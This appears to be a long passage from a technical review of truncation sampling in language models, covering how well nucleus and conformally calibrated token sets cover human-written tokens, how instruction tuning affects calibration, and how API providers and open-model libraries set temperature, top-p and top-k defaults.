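They also trained a classifier on texts from all 37 settings, and it was at least 95 per cent accurate on each. When they used news articles from a different source as the human texts, its average accuracy fell to 72 per cent. The classifier had apparently learned peculiarities of both its human examples and the machine text, so its accuracy overstates how easily the effects of sampling can be detected.

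Truncation can't be the whole cause of the difference, because some of it remains without truncation. Sui (2026), in *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers*, gave 28 open models the openings of published short stories and had them write the next sentence at temperature 1 without truncation. Each model then scored its own sentence and the original. The average −log P per token was typically two to four times as high for the original sentences, and instruction tuning widened the gap in most model families.

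However, a model has an advantage when it scores its own writing. When Llama 3.1 8B Instruct did the scoring, human sentences were only 2 to 16 per cent more surprising than sentences by four other instruction-tuned models. Sui left truncation off to keep the estimate conservative, because truncation makes a model's text even more predictable.

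## Measured coverage of nucleus sets and calibrated sets

The exclusion counts roughly matched the nominal 90 per cent. In an earlier test, however, Ravfogel and colleagues (2023) concluded that a nucleus with p = .9 does not contain the true token 90 per cent of the time.

### Thresholds for the OPT models

"Conformal Nucleus Sampling" tested OPT, a family of open models, in sizes from 125 million to 30 billion parameters. It recorded the next-token distribution at all 245,923 positions in 10,000 sentences from English Wikipedia, then sorted the positions by entropy into ten groups of equal size. The share of true tokens inside the p = .9 nucleus varied between groups instead of staying at 90 per cent.

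For each group they also computed the threshold that conformal calibration gives for 90 per cent coverage. Every threshold was above .9, and thresholds were highest where entropy was lowest. They interpreted this as overconfidence that is worst when the model seems most certain. They saw it particularly at function words, where the model gave most of the probability to a few candidates but writers used a wider range.

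With calibration on all positions together, the threshold was again above the target at every coverage level tested. The excess was somewhat larger for larger models, which is unusual because most measures of a language model improve with size.

Recalibration had little effect on generated text. The 350-million-parameter model continued 1,000 web-page openings of 35 words each for up to 200 tokens, with p at each position set to the threshold for that position's entropy group. The text scored .933 on MAUVE, against .920 for ordinary nucleus sampling. On BERTScore, which uses a neural network to compare the meaning of generated text with a reference, it scored .840 against .843.

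The MAUVE difference could easily be due to chance. Ulmer, Zerva and Martins (2024), in *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Language Generation with Nearest Neighbors*, generated text from the same model with five random seeds, and the MAUVE score of ordinary nucleus sampling varied by about .02.

### Why a perfect model can look overconfident

Ravfogel and colleagues call a model overconfident if its calibrated threshold is above the target. But a model with exactly correct probabilities would often fail this test too, because of how they define the score. (This argument is an addition here and does not come from their paper.)

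The score of a position is the total probability of the true token and all tokens ranked above it. Suppose the model gives "Paris" a probability of .99, and "Paris" does come next 99% of the time. The score is then at least .99 whichever token comes next, so the calibrated threshold can't be lower than .99. Yet the p = .9 nucleus already contains "Paris", so its coverage is .99.

The effect remains when other kinds of position are mixed in. Suppose the model is exactly right everywhere, half of all positions are like this one, and at the other half thousands of tokens are equally likely, so the scores there are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

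| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Coverage of the p = .9 nucleus | .945 |
| Lowest p that gives 90 per cent coverage | .81 |
| Threshold from the sorted scores | .99 |

With p = .81, the nucleus covers 99 per cent of true tokens at the peaked positions and 81 per cent at the flat ones, for an average of 90 per cent. But fewer than half of all the scores are below .99, so the 90th-percentile score is .99. It is higher than .81 because nucleus sampling also keeps the token that carries the total past p, and the score does not account for this. If the score left out the true token's own probability, the 90th percentile would be .81.

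The error is largest where one token dominates, so even a perfect model would show the pattern that Ravfogel and colleagues found, in which apparent overconfidence is highest at low entropy. If larger models make more peaked predictions, the same error could also produce some of the decline with size. It is unclear how much of the measured excess comes from this error. Ravfogel and colleagues note that at low entropy the top token alone can have a probability above .9, so no choice of set size brings coverage to exactly 90 per cent.

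Ulmer and colleagues provide some evidence that the thresholds are too high. They used the same entropy-group method to calibrate OPT to a target of 90 per cent coverage, and the resulting sets covered 99 per cent.

### Comparing the two findings

Ulmer and colleagues also measured the coverage of an ordinary p = .9 nucleus on 1,000 sentences from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. Coverage was 89.1 per cent for the 350-million-parameter OPT and 89.5 per cent for the 1.3-billion-parameter one. That is about two points below the five-model average of Garcés Arias and colleagues, and close to the 89.9 per cent they report for Falcon2 11B, the lowest of their individual models. Most of the disagreement between the two studies disappears when coverage is counted over tokens in both.

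The table compares the study that found overconfidence with the one that found a match.

| | OPT thresholds, 2023 | Exclusion counts, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | OPT, 125 million to 30 billion parameters | GPT2-XL, Qwen2 7B, Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B, Falcon2 11B |
| Texts | Wikipedia | Fiction, news and Wikipedia |
| Context | Earlier words of one sentence, which averages 25 tokens | A prompt and up to 256 tokens of the text |
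| Grouping | Ten entropy groups, and all positions together | All positions together |
| Main quantity | Threshold needed for a given coverage | Share of tokens outside the p = .9 set |

The choice of quantity can explain much of the disagreement, because a threshold well above 0.9 is compatible with coverage of 90 percent or more.

Grouping also explains part of it, because errors in different entropy groups can cancel in an overall average. But grouping can't explain the high thresholds that Ravfogel and colleagues also found for all positions together.

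Context length probably matters, although neither study tested it. A model given a sentence from the middle of an article, without the rest, has little information for predicting the first few words. In Ulmer and colleagues' test on separate sentences, the p = .9 nucleus held about 5 per cent of the vocabulary on average, or roughly 2,500 tokens. In Garcés Arias and colleagues' test, it held 86 tokens. An isolated sentence is also unlike the documents in the training data, and the argument that training makes a model roughly calibrated applies only to text like the training data. Running one model on the same sentences with and without the rest of the article would show whether context length matters.

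The models may also differ. Garcés Arias and colleagues' five-model average and their rates for the other three models imply that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B have an average exclusion rate of about 7.8 per cent, against 10.1 for Falcon2 11B. Since the five models differ by more than two points, OPT could be a little worse than all of them. The kind of text is the least likely explanation, because both studies used Wikipedia and Garcés Arias and colleagues found nearly the same nucleus exclusion rate there (7.9 per cent) as on fiction (7.4).

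Comparisons with human guesses point mostly the other way. Jacobs and Grobol fitted a regression to people's sentence completions and found the models underconfident, because they spread probability more evenly than people's answers were spread. The models perhaps assigned slightly too much probability only to the completions that nearly everyone gave. Predicting people's completions is a different task from predicting running text, as the previous section explained, so this finding can't be used to decide between the other two results.

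### Calibrating on similar contexts

Ravfogel and colleagues calibrated each position against others with similar entropy, which may have nothing else in common with it. Ulmer and colleagues instead use positions where the model's internal state is similar. They first run the model over held-out text and store, for every position, the vector from the decoder's last layer and the score of the true token. To generate a token, they do the following:

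1. Take the model's current vector and find the 100 nearest stored vectors.
2. Give each neighbour a weight of exp(−d²/τ), where d is its distance and τ is a constant tuned on the calibration data.
3. Divide every weight by 1 plus the sum of all the weights.
4. Use as p the lowest score at which the neighbours with that score or a lower one have a total weight of at least .9.

Because of the 1 in step 3, weights that sum to 4 before division sum to only 4/5 afterwards, so no score reaches .9 and the sampler must keep the whole vocabulary. It can drop a token only if the weights sum to at least 9 before division. Contexts unlike anything in the calibration text therefore get large sets.

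This method has a weaker coverage guarantee than ordinary conformal prediction. It guarantees the target coverage minus a penalty that depends on how much each neighbour's distribution differs from the new position's, and nobody can measure those differences. The proof also assumes that the weights don't depend on the data, but this method's weights do. The evidence for the method is therefore mostly experimental.

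For OPT, Ulmer and colleagues calibrated on 10,000 Wikipedia sentences and tested on the 1,000 sentences from OpenWebText, with a target coverage of 90 per cent. They also sorted the test positions into 75 groups by set size and took the lowest coverage of any group.

| Model | Rule | Coverage, per cent | Share of vocabulary kept, per cent | Coverage in worst group, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
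| OPT 350M | Nucleus, p = .9 | 89.1 | 5 | 71 |
| OPT 350M | Calibrated by entropy group | 99.1 | 90 | 91 |
| OPT 350M | Calibrated on neighbours | 94.3 | 17 | 80 |
| OPT 1.3B | Nucleus, p = .9 | 89.5 | 5 | 0 |
| OPT 1.3B | Calibrated by entropy group | 99.1 | 88 | 95 |
| OPT 1.3B | Calibrated on neighbours | 95.4 | 20 | 83 |

Calibration by entropy group kept nearly the whole vocabulary, so sampling from its sets is almost the same as plain sampling. The error in the score may contribute to this, but it is small at flat positions, so it probably isn't the whole cause. The neighbour method kept about a fifth as many tokens and still covered more than the target. Compared with the ordinary nucleus, it kept three to four times as many tokens and covered five or six points more.

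The worst group, where the nucleus had zero coverage, must be tiny, because the shortfall in groups with coverage below 90 per cent averaged only about one percentage point over all positions. The neighbour method reduced this shortfall to nearly zero.

Ulmer and colleagues also tested translation from German and Japanese into English, using two sizes of the M2M100 model. The ordinary nucleus did much worse on this task.

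| Model and language | Nucleus coverage, per cent | Vocabulary kept, per cent | Neighbour method coverage, per cent | Vocabulary kept, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400M, German | 92.1 | 48 | 83.3 | 17 |
| 400M, Japanese | 92.6 | 54 | 84.7 | 18 |
| 1.2B, German | 83.4 | 38 | 88.7 | 25 |
| 1.2B, Japanese | 79.6 | 42 | 89.0 | 30 |

When the larger model translated Japanese, a p = .9 nucleus missed one correct token in five, about twice the nominal rate, even though it contained 42 per cent of the vocabulary on average. That average is misleading because the nucleus was either small or very large, often between 60,000 and 80,000 tokens. The larger model also had lower coverage than the smaller one, which matches the direction of Ravfogel and colleagues' finding on model size, although coverage did not decline with size in the two OPT models.

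The neighbour method fell 1 to 7 percentage points short of its target coverage in all four translation tests. Tuning τ to raise coverage further made the sets too large to be useful. Calibration by entropy group reached over 99 per cent coverage in every test, but its sets contained at least 94 per cent of the vocabulary.

In another experiment, Ulmer and colleagues simulated a change of domain by adding random noise to OPT's input vectors. The ordinary nucleus hardly changed in size and its coverage fell, while the neighbour method's sets grew and their coverage stayed near the target. In the German translation test, nucleus size followed entropy closely (a rank correlation of .87), but the neighbour method's sets were slightly smaller where entropy was higher (−.14). The neighbours therefore supply information that the next-token distribution doesn't contain.

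None of this improved the text much. The MAUVE scores on OPT were between .90 and .93 for top-k sampling with k = 10, nucleus sampling and every calibrated variant, with margins of .01 to .03. The translation scores were also almost identical, but that comparison is weak because Ulmer and colleagues generated translations at a temperature of 0.1, at which most samplers nearly always choose the top token. The method must also search the stored vectors at every generated token, which slows generation.

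A coverage target gives little control at the low end. With a target of 10 per cent, the 350-million-parameter OPT still had 47.6 per cent coverage, because a set must contain at least one token and a model's top token is right about half the time.

### Gemma and the 847-token set

Kotla and Kotla applied standard conformal calibration to Gemma-2B, an open model with a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens. They calibrated on 3,000 questions from SQuAD, a reading test in which each answer is a phrase from a given passage, and tested on another 2,000. They took the first token of the reference answer as the true token. For a target of 90 per cent coverage, the threshold was .9847. The sets covered 91.2 per cent of the true tokens and contained 847 tokens on average, with a median of 612.

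The high threshold has at least two possible causes besides overconfidence. One is the error in the score, which matters because many of the predictions were peaked. On 847 of the 2,000 test questions (the same number by coincidence), the model gave the true token a probability above .5. The other is that a correct answer can be worded in several ways. After "The capital of France is", one of the calibrated sets contained "Paris", "the", "a" and "located". The last three could each begin a correct answer, but none would match a reference answer that starts with "Paris". Some of the lost probability therefore went to other wordings of the same answer.

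The sets are large because the tokens ranked roughly from 100th to 1,000th together hold a few per cent of the probability, with very little on each. Kotla and Kotla instead attribute the large sets to roughly 250,000 tokens that almost never occur, but their own figures don't support this. The tokens ranked after the first 1,000 had a combined probability of only .031 per cent on average, while a cut at .9847 leaves out up to 1.5 per cent, so a nucleus can usually reach .9847 without any of them.

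To remedy this, they first delete about 200,000 tokens from the vocabulary: control and reserved tokens, and any token whose probability never exceeded .00001 in 1,000 validation samples. They then sharpen the distribution with a temperature of 0.1 before calibrating. The table shows their results.

| Method | Coverage, per cent | Average tokens kept |
|---|---|---|
| Standard calibration | 91.2 | 847 |
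| Smaller vocabulary only | 90.8 | 142 |
| Temperature 0.1 only | 76.4 | 3.1 |
| Smaller vocabulary and temperature 0.1 | 89.7 | 4.3 |
| Smaller vocabulary and temperature 0.05 | 72.3 | 1.8 |

The 4.3-token result needs caution, because the coverage in two of the other rows should be impossible. Sharpening can change the size of the sets but not the coverage guarantee, provided that the calibration and test questions get the same treatment. With 3,000 calibration questions and 2,000 test questions, measured coverage has a standard deviation of about 0.9 percentage points. The coverage of 76.4 per cent is more than 15 standard deviations below the target, and the 72.3 per cent is about 20 below.

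The threshold probably came from scores computed at a different temperature. Applying .9847 to a sharpened distribution would keep very few tokens and miss many answers. This is a guess, because the published procedure recomputes the scores after sharpening.

The difference between the third and fourth rows is also hard to explain. A temperature of 0.1 raises every ratio between two probabilities to the tenth power, so a token with a probability of .00001 ends up with a probability near zero. Deleting such tokens beforehand should change neither the sets nor the coverage, unless the model gave some control token a high probability, but the reported coverage rises by 13 points.

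They also tried the method on Wikipedia text. With the threshold from SQuAD, coverage was 88.4 per cent and the sets averaged 6.7 tokens. After recalibration, coverage was 90.1 per cent with 5.9 tokens. Changing the threshold alone could raise coverage only by adding tokens to the sets, so something else must have changed between the two runs. Garcés Arias and colleagues found that top-k sampling with k = 10 excluded 20 per cent of Wikipedia tokens, using mostly larger models. A set that varies in size can do better than a fixed k, but halving the misses with fewer tokens would be a surprisingly large gain.

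A sampler restricted to the smaller vocabulary would never finish a text, because the end token is among the deleted control tokens. As defined, the set keeps only tokens whose score is at or below the threshold. It is therefore empty when the top token's score exceeds the threshold, whereas an ordinary nucleus always keeps the top token. This would explain why coverage was only 91.3 per cent at the questions where the true token had a probability above .5. Such a token always ranks first, so only an empty set can leave it out.

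### Calibration before and after instruction training

All the coverage figures so far are for models trained only to predict text. Most people use models that developers have trained further to follow instructions, and this training changes the probabilities.

Most tests of calibration use the expected calibration error (ECE), which groups predictions by the probability of the top choice and averages the gap between that probability and how often the choice is correct. *Full-ECE* (2024) argues that this ignores most of the probabilities a sampler uses, because a sampler can draw any token, and proposes checking every token's probability instead. If, among all tokens given a probability of q in any context, a share q turned out to be the true token, then adding this up over every probability above a floor shows that the average coverage of epsilon-sampling would equal its average retained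 mass. The same doesn't follow for nucleus or top-k sampling, because whether they keep a token also depends on the probabilities of the other tokens. Rare tokens make this kind of calibration hard to measure, and recent comparisons of models before and after instruction training mostly use ECE on questions with a checkable answer.

By that measure, models trained only on text do fairly well. Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 tests on models from the Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama families. They drew 50 answers to each question, grouped answers with the same meaning, and compared the share of the largest group with how often that answer was right. The base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, even those with a billion parameters or fewer, and more capable models were no better calibrated than weaker ones. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) cites their work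 and draws the same conclusion for next-token predictions. Exceptions include the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, shown in the next table.

Instruction training usually makes calibration worse, though the amount depends on the method. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared six models before and after instruction training. Accuracy rose by 3.7 per cent on average, and calibration error rose by 13.1 per cent. Putting the questions into the chat format these models expect added another 2.7 per cent to the error. Nakkiran and colleagues found that the base version of Mistral 7B and a version trained on example answers were better calibrated than a version trained further with direct preference optimisation, which teaches a model to favour answers that people prefer.

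They attribute this to the training objective. Training a model to predict example answers uses the same loss as pretraining, which favours calibration, whereas training on preferences or rewards does not. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds that most benchmarks score both "I don't know" and a wrong answer as zero, which rewards confident guessing.

However, training on example answers can harm calibration. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) fine-tuned three base models on Alpaca, a set of instructions with example answers, and measured their calibration error on hard multiple-choice questions. Label smoothing, in the last column, trains the model to keep a fixed share of its probability for tokens other than the one in the example.

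| Model | Base | After fine-tuning | With label smoothing of .2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | .056 | .062 | .062 |
| Mistral 7B | .044 | .074 | .126 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | .216 | .439 | .120 |

The error doubled for Llama and rose slightly for Gemma. Smoothing reversed the increase for Llama but made Mistral's error worse. The models answered fewer than one question in five correctly, so these results may not carry over to easier text.

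Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, come closest to the question of coverage, because they measured the loss on human writing. Using models of up to 72 billion parameters on Wikipedia articles, stories and code, they compared each model's loss on the human continuation with the entropy of its own text, which should be equal if the model is calibrated. In base models the entropy was higher and kept rising as the generated text grew longer, and on ordinary text larger models did little better than small ones. They estimate that reducing the gap tenfold would take about ten billion times as much data. The gap arises mostly because the model continues from text that contains its own mistakes, so it is only weak evidence about coverage on human text.

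Instruction training reduced the entropy and raised the loss on human writing, and in the largest models the entropy ended up too low. The lower entropy and higher loss both suggest lower nucleus coverage at the same p, because lower entropy means smaller sets and a higher loss means that the model gives the writer's tokens less probability on average. They don't prove it, since a token can lose probability and still stay inside the set.

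Overconfidence can lower a nucleus set's coverage. Suppose a base model gives its top token a probability of .80 and is right 80 per cent of the time. The p = .9 nucleus has to include more tokens, and if their probabilities are right too, its coverage is at least .9. After instruction training, the model gives the same token .95 and is right 83 per cent of the time. The nucleus now contains only that token, so its coverage is .83, even though the model has become more accurate. The coverage of top-k sampling with k = 50 would hardly change, as long as the other good tokens stay near the top of the ranking.

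It is still unclear how large this effect is on ordinary text. None of these studies measures how often an instruction-trained model's nucleus contains the token the writer used. Garcés Arias and colleagues call for comparing the same model before and after such training, with identical sampling settings, which would measure the effect directly.

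## How deployed systems set the cut

Researchers in the experiments above chose the cut themselves and could read the model's probabilities. Most people use a model through a company's interface or a software library, where someone else has usually chosen some or all of the settings.

### What the large providers allow

A request to a hosted model through the provider's application programming interface (API) can include fields named `temperature`, `top_p` and `top_k`. The newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic mostly reject these fields. The table combines the rules in OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-6* with those in RubyDoc.info's *Anthropic::Models::Beta::MessageCreateParams*, a reference page generated from the code of Anthropic's Ruby library.

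| Models | Temperature | Top-p | Top-k |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | not supported | not supported | not offered |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | only with reasoning off | only with reasoning off | not offered |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 to 1 | adjustable | adjustable |
| Claude models released after Opus 4.6 | 1.0 only | .99 or higher only | refused |

"Reasoning" here is text that the model writes to work through a problem before it answers. GPT-6 Astra has five reasoning levels, from low to max. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists no way to turn reasoning off, so the sampling settings are never available on that model.

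The default temperature is 1.0 at both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to La Rosa, who checked their reference documentation in July 2026. OpenAI's default top-p is 1, which removes nothing. Anthropic's parameter list gives no default for top-p or top-k.

OpenAI has restricted sampling settings on its reasoning models for longer than Anthropic has on Claude. *OpenAI Chat Completions API Reference*, an independent summary last checked against the official pages in March 2026, lists o1, o3, o4-mini and GPT-5 as not supporting temperature.

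Anthropic tightened its limits on sampling settings in steps. Starting with Claude Opus 4.1, released in August 2025, a request could set temperature or top-p but not both, according to Anthropic's *Release Notes*. Its *Claude Platform release notes* cover the later steps. Opus 4.7, released on 16 April 2026, returned an error for any non-default value of temperature, top-p or top-k. Opus 4.8 did the same in May and Sonnet 5 in June. Anthropic removed the three settings from its Python library in August, and code that sets them can fail on Haiku 5.5, released in October. The restriction doesn't cover every model after Opus 4.6, since Sonnet 4.6 still accepts the settings.

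Neither OpenAI's guide nor Anthropic's release notes give a reason. *Opus 4.7 Breaking Changes, Bedrock GA & Vision Guide* (2026), a third-party guide, repeats the advice to omit the settings and control output style through the prompt. One possible motive is to protect Anthropic's text watermark, a hidden signal that marks text as machine-written. Anthropic warns that Sonnet 4.6 text might not carry the watermark if the request changed temperature, top-p or top-k. Many text watermarks work by biasing the random choice between tokens, and a tight cut leaves fewer tokens to choose from. But Opus 4.7 rejected the settings more than six months before Anthropic announced a watermark for it, and the release notes don't connect the two.

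Google has been more permissive. An example in TanStack's *Moving Sampling Options into modelOptions*, a guide to a programming library, sends Gemini 3.1 Pro a temperature of 0.3 and a top-p of 0.9. Google's own developer guide to Gemini 3 recommends keeping the temperature at its default of 1.0 and warns that lower values can cause loops or worse results on hard reasoning tasks.

Companies that resell access add their own rules. According to AWS's page *Claude Fable 5.1*, a request may set a temperature of 1.0 or a top-p of .99, but not both. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many providers, ignores temperature, top-p and top-k for Claude Sonnet 5. Its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* shows a request with temperature 0.5, p = .9 and k = 50 that succeeds although none of the values has any effect. The same request fails when sent directly to Anthropic. A researcher who used OpenRouter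 could therefore report results "for p = .9" when the model had run with its default settings.

### Inherited settings in open models

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can choose any cut. Many models include a file, `generation_config.json`, with the developer's recommended settings, which can supply any values the user leaves unset. The file for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct sets a temperature of 0.6 and p = .9, with no k. The one for Qwen3 8B sets a temperature of 0.6, p = .95 and k = 20, and the one for Gemma 3 12B sets p = .95 and k = 64, with no temperature. Mistral suggests a much lower temperature of 0.15 in its model cards, as La Rosa notes.

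The library that runs the model fills in any settings that the file and the user leave out. The next table shows what happens when a user runs Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and sets only p = .95. Hugging Face Transformers is a general library for running open models, vLLM is a server for handling many requests at once, and llama.cpp runs compressed models on ordinary computers. The values are the programs' defaults as of 2025, and La Rosa found the same temperatures for the Llama file and llama.cpp in July 2026.

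| Software | Temperature | Top-k | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers | 0.6, from the file | 50, from the library | temperature, top-k, top-p |
| vLLM server | 0.6, from the file | none | temperature, top-k, top-p |
| llama.cpp | 0.8, from the program | 40, from the program | top-k, top-p, temperature |

llama.cpp also applies min-p with b = .05. So one model and one request give three different truncation sets. Quach and colleagues' experiment on radiology reports inherited its k = 50 from a library in the same way.

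The inherited top-k cut caps the size of the set and can also make the nucleus smaller. The Transformers library applies top-k first, rescales the surviving probabilities to sum to one, and then adds them up to find the nucleus. Because rescaling raises each surviving probability, the total can reach p with fewer tokens.

The example after "She opened the" shows this at temperature 1. With k = 6 alone, the sampler keeps the six tokens from "door" to "gate", which have a total probability of .91. With p = .9 alone, it keeps the same six. Now apply k = 6 and then p = .9:

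1. The top-k cut keeps the six tokens and divides each probability by .91.
2. The first four tokens then total .76/.91 = .835, which is below .9.
3. Adding "box" brings the total to .84/.91 = .923, so the nucleus rule stops there.

The sampler keeps five tokens and drops "gate", which either rule alone would have kept. The retained mass is .84, although the user asked for at least .9. In general, if the top-k set has mass Z under the distribution the sampler cuts, applying top-k before the nucleus rule guarantees a retained mass of only p × Z. If the software had applied the nucleus rule first, both rules would have kept all six tokens.

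The loss is much larger when the distribution is flat. Suppose 10,000 tokens are equally likely and the user sets only p = .95, expecting to keep 9,500 of them. The inherited k = 50 first cuts the set to 50 tokens, each with a rescaled probability of .02, and the nucleus rule then keeps 48 of those. Together they hold .0048 of the original probability.

Garcés Arias and colleagues' counts on human writing give a rough idea of the cost. A cut at p = .95 excluded 3.9 per cent of the writers' tokens and a cut at k = 50 excluded 8.1 per cent. The combined set is never larger than the top-50 set, so a user who sets p = .95 and inherits k = 50 excludes at least 8.1 per cent, more than twice what the chosen setting suggests. (These counts are for base models at temperature 1, and a temperature of 0.6 would shrink the nucleus further.)

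In Transformers, setting k to 0 turns off the top-k cut, and printing the final generation configuration shows which other values the user has inherited.

### What an outside user can measure

Documentation gives settings but not their effects. A page that recommends p = .95, for example, omits how many tokens the set usually holds and how often it excludes the word a person would have written. For Claude models after Opus 4.6, the documentation restricts what a user may send but leaves open whether the provider makes its own cut when a request specifies none.

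Reference pages can also be out of date. A May 2026 version of Anthropic's main reference page listed Opus 4.7 among the available models and gave the temperature range as 0 to 1, but didn't mention that Opus 4.7 accepted only the default value.

With an open-weight model, a user can count how many tokens in human-written text truncation would exclude, as Garcés Arias and colleagues did. Hosted models don't return enough information for this. OpenAI's guide tells developers to remove the fields that request token probabilities whenever reasoning is on, so GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol never return any. Anthropic's parameter list has no field for requesting them.

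Where OpenAI returns probabilities, it has limited them to the 20 most likely tokens at each position. That is sometimes enough to tell whether a nucleus would exclude the writer's token. If the token is on the list, adding up the probabilities of the tokens ranked above it gives the answer. If it isn't, and the 20 listed tokens total .93, a p = .9 nucleus must exclude it. If they total .70, the token could be in the nucleus or outside it. This uncertainty arises in flat contexts, where probability is spread over many tokens and a top-k cut removes the most probability.

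The test is also slow. The interface returns probabilities for tokens that the model generates, so checking a human text means sending the text up to each position, requesting one more token, and comparing the result with the token that actually comes next. Repeating Garcés Arias and colleagues' count this way would take up to about 1.3 million requests per model.

A chat model may also answer the text instead of continuing it. Anthropic's interface helps with this by letting the user write the start of the model's reply for the model to continue. But Claude Fable 5 rejects such requests, and Haiku 5.5 can return an error for them.

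An outsider who can't see the probabilities can still test for a cut by sending the same request many times and counting the tokens that come back. After "She opened the", the model gives "drawer" a probability of .05. Without a cut, the chance of never seeing "drawer" in 100 draws would be .95^100, or about 1 in 170, so its absence would be good evidence of a cut. Rare tokens need far more draws. A token with a probability of .0001 needs about 30,000 draws in a single context to have a 95 per cent chance of appearing. For the test to work, the outsider also needs to know the probability the model gave the token.

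Reasoning makes the counts still harder to interpret. Claude Fable 5 always reasons before it answers, and Anthropic never returns the raw reasoning. This hidden text differs between requests, and the first visible word depends on it as well as on the prompt. Repeated requests with the same prompt therefore sample that word from many different contexts, which the user can't fully see. The cut may remove a word in one context and keep it in another, so the user can't work out the truncation set at any one position from the counts.

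Whole answers are easier to test. Quach and colleagues' simplest baseline calibrates only the number of answers to sample, so it needs a set of prompts and a way to judge whether each answer is acceptable, but no probabilities. A user can therefore apply it to a model that returns only text. The guarantee holds only while the provider leaves the model and its sampling settings unchanged after calibration, and an outside user has no sure way to check that.
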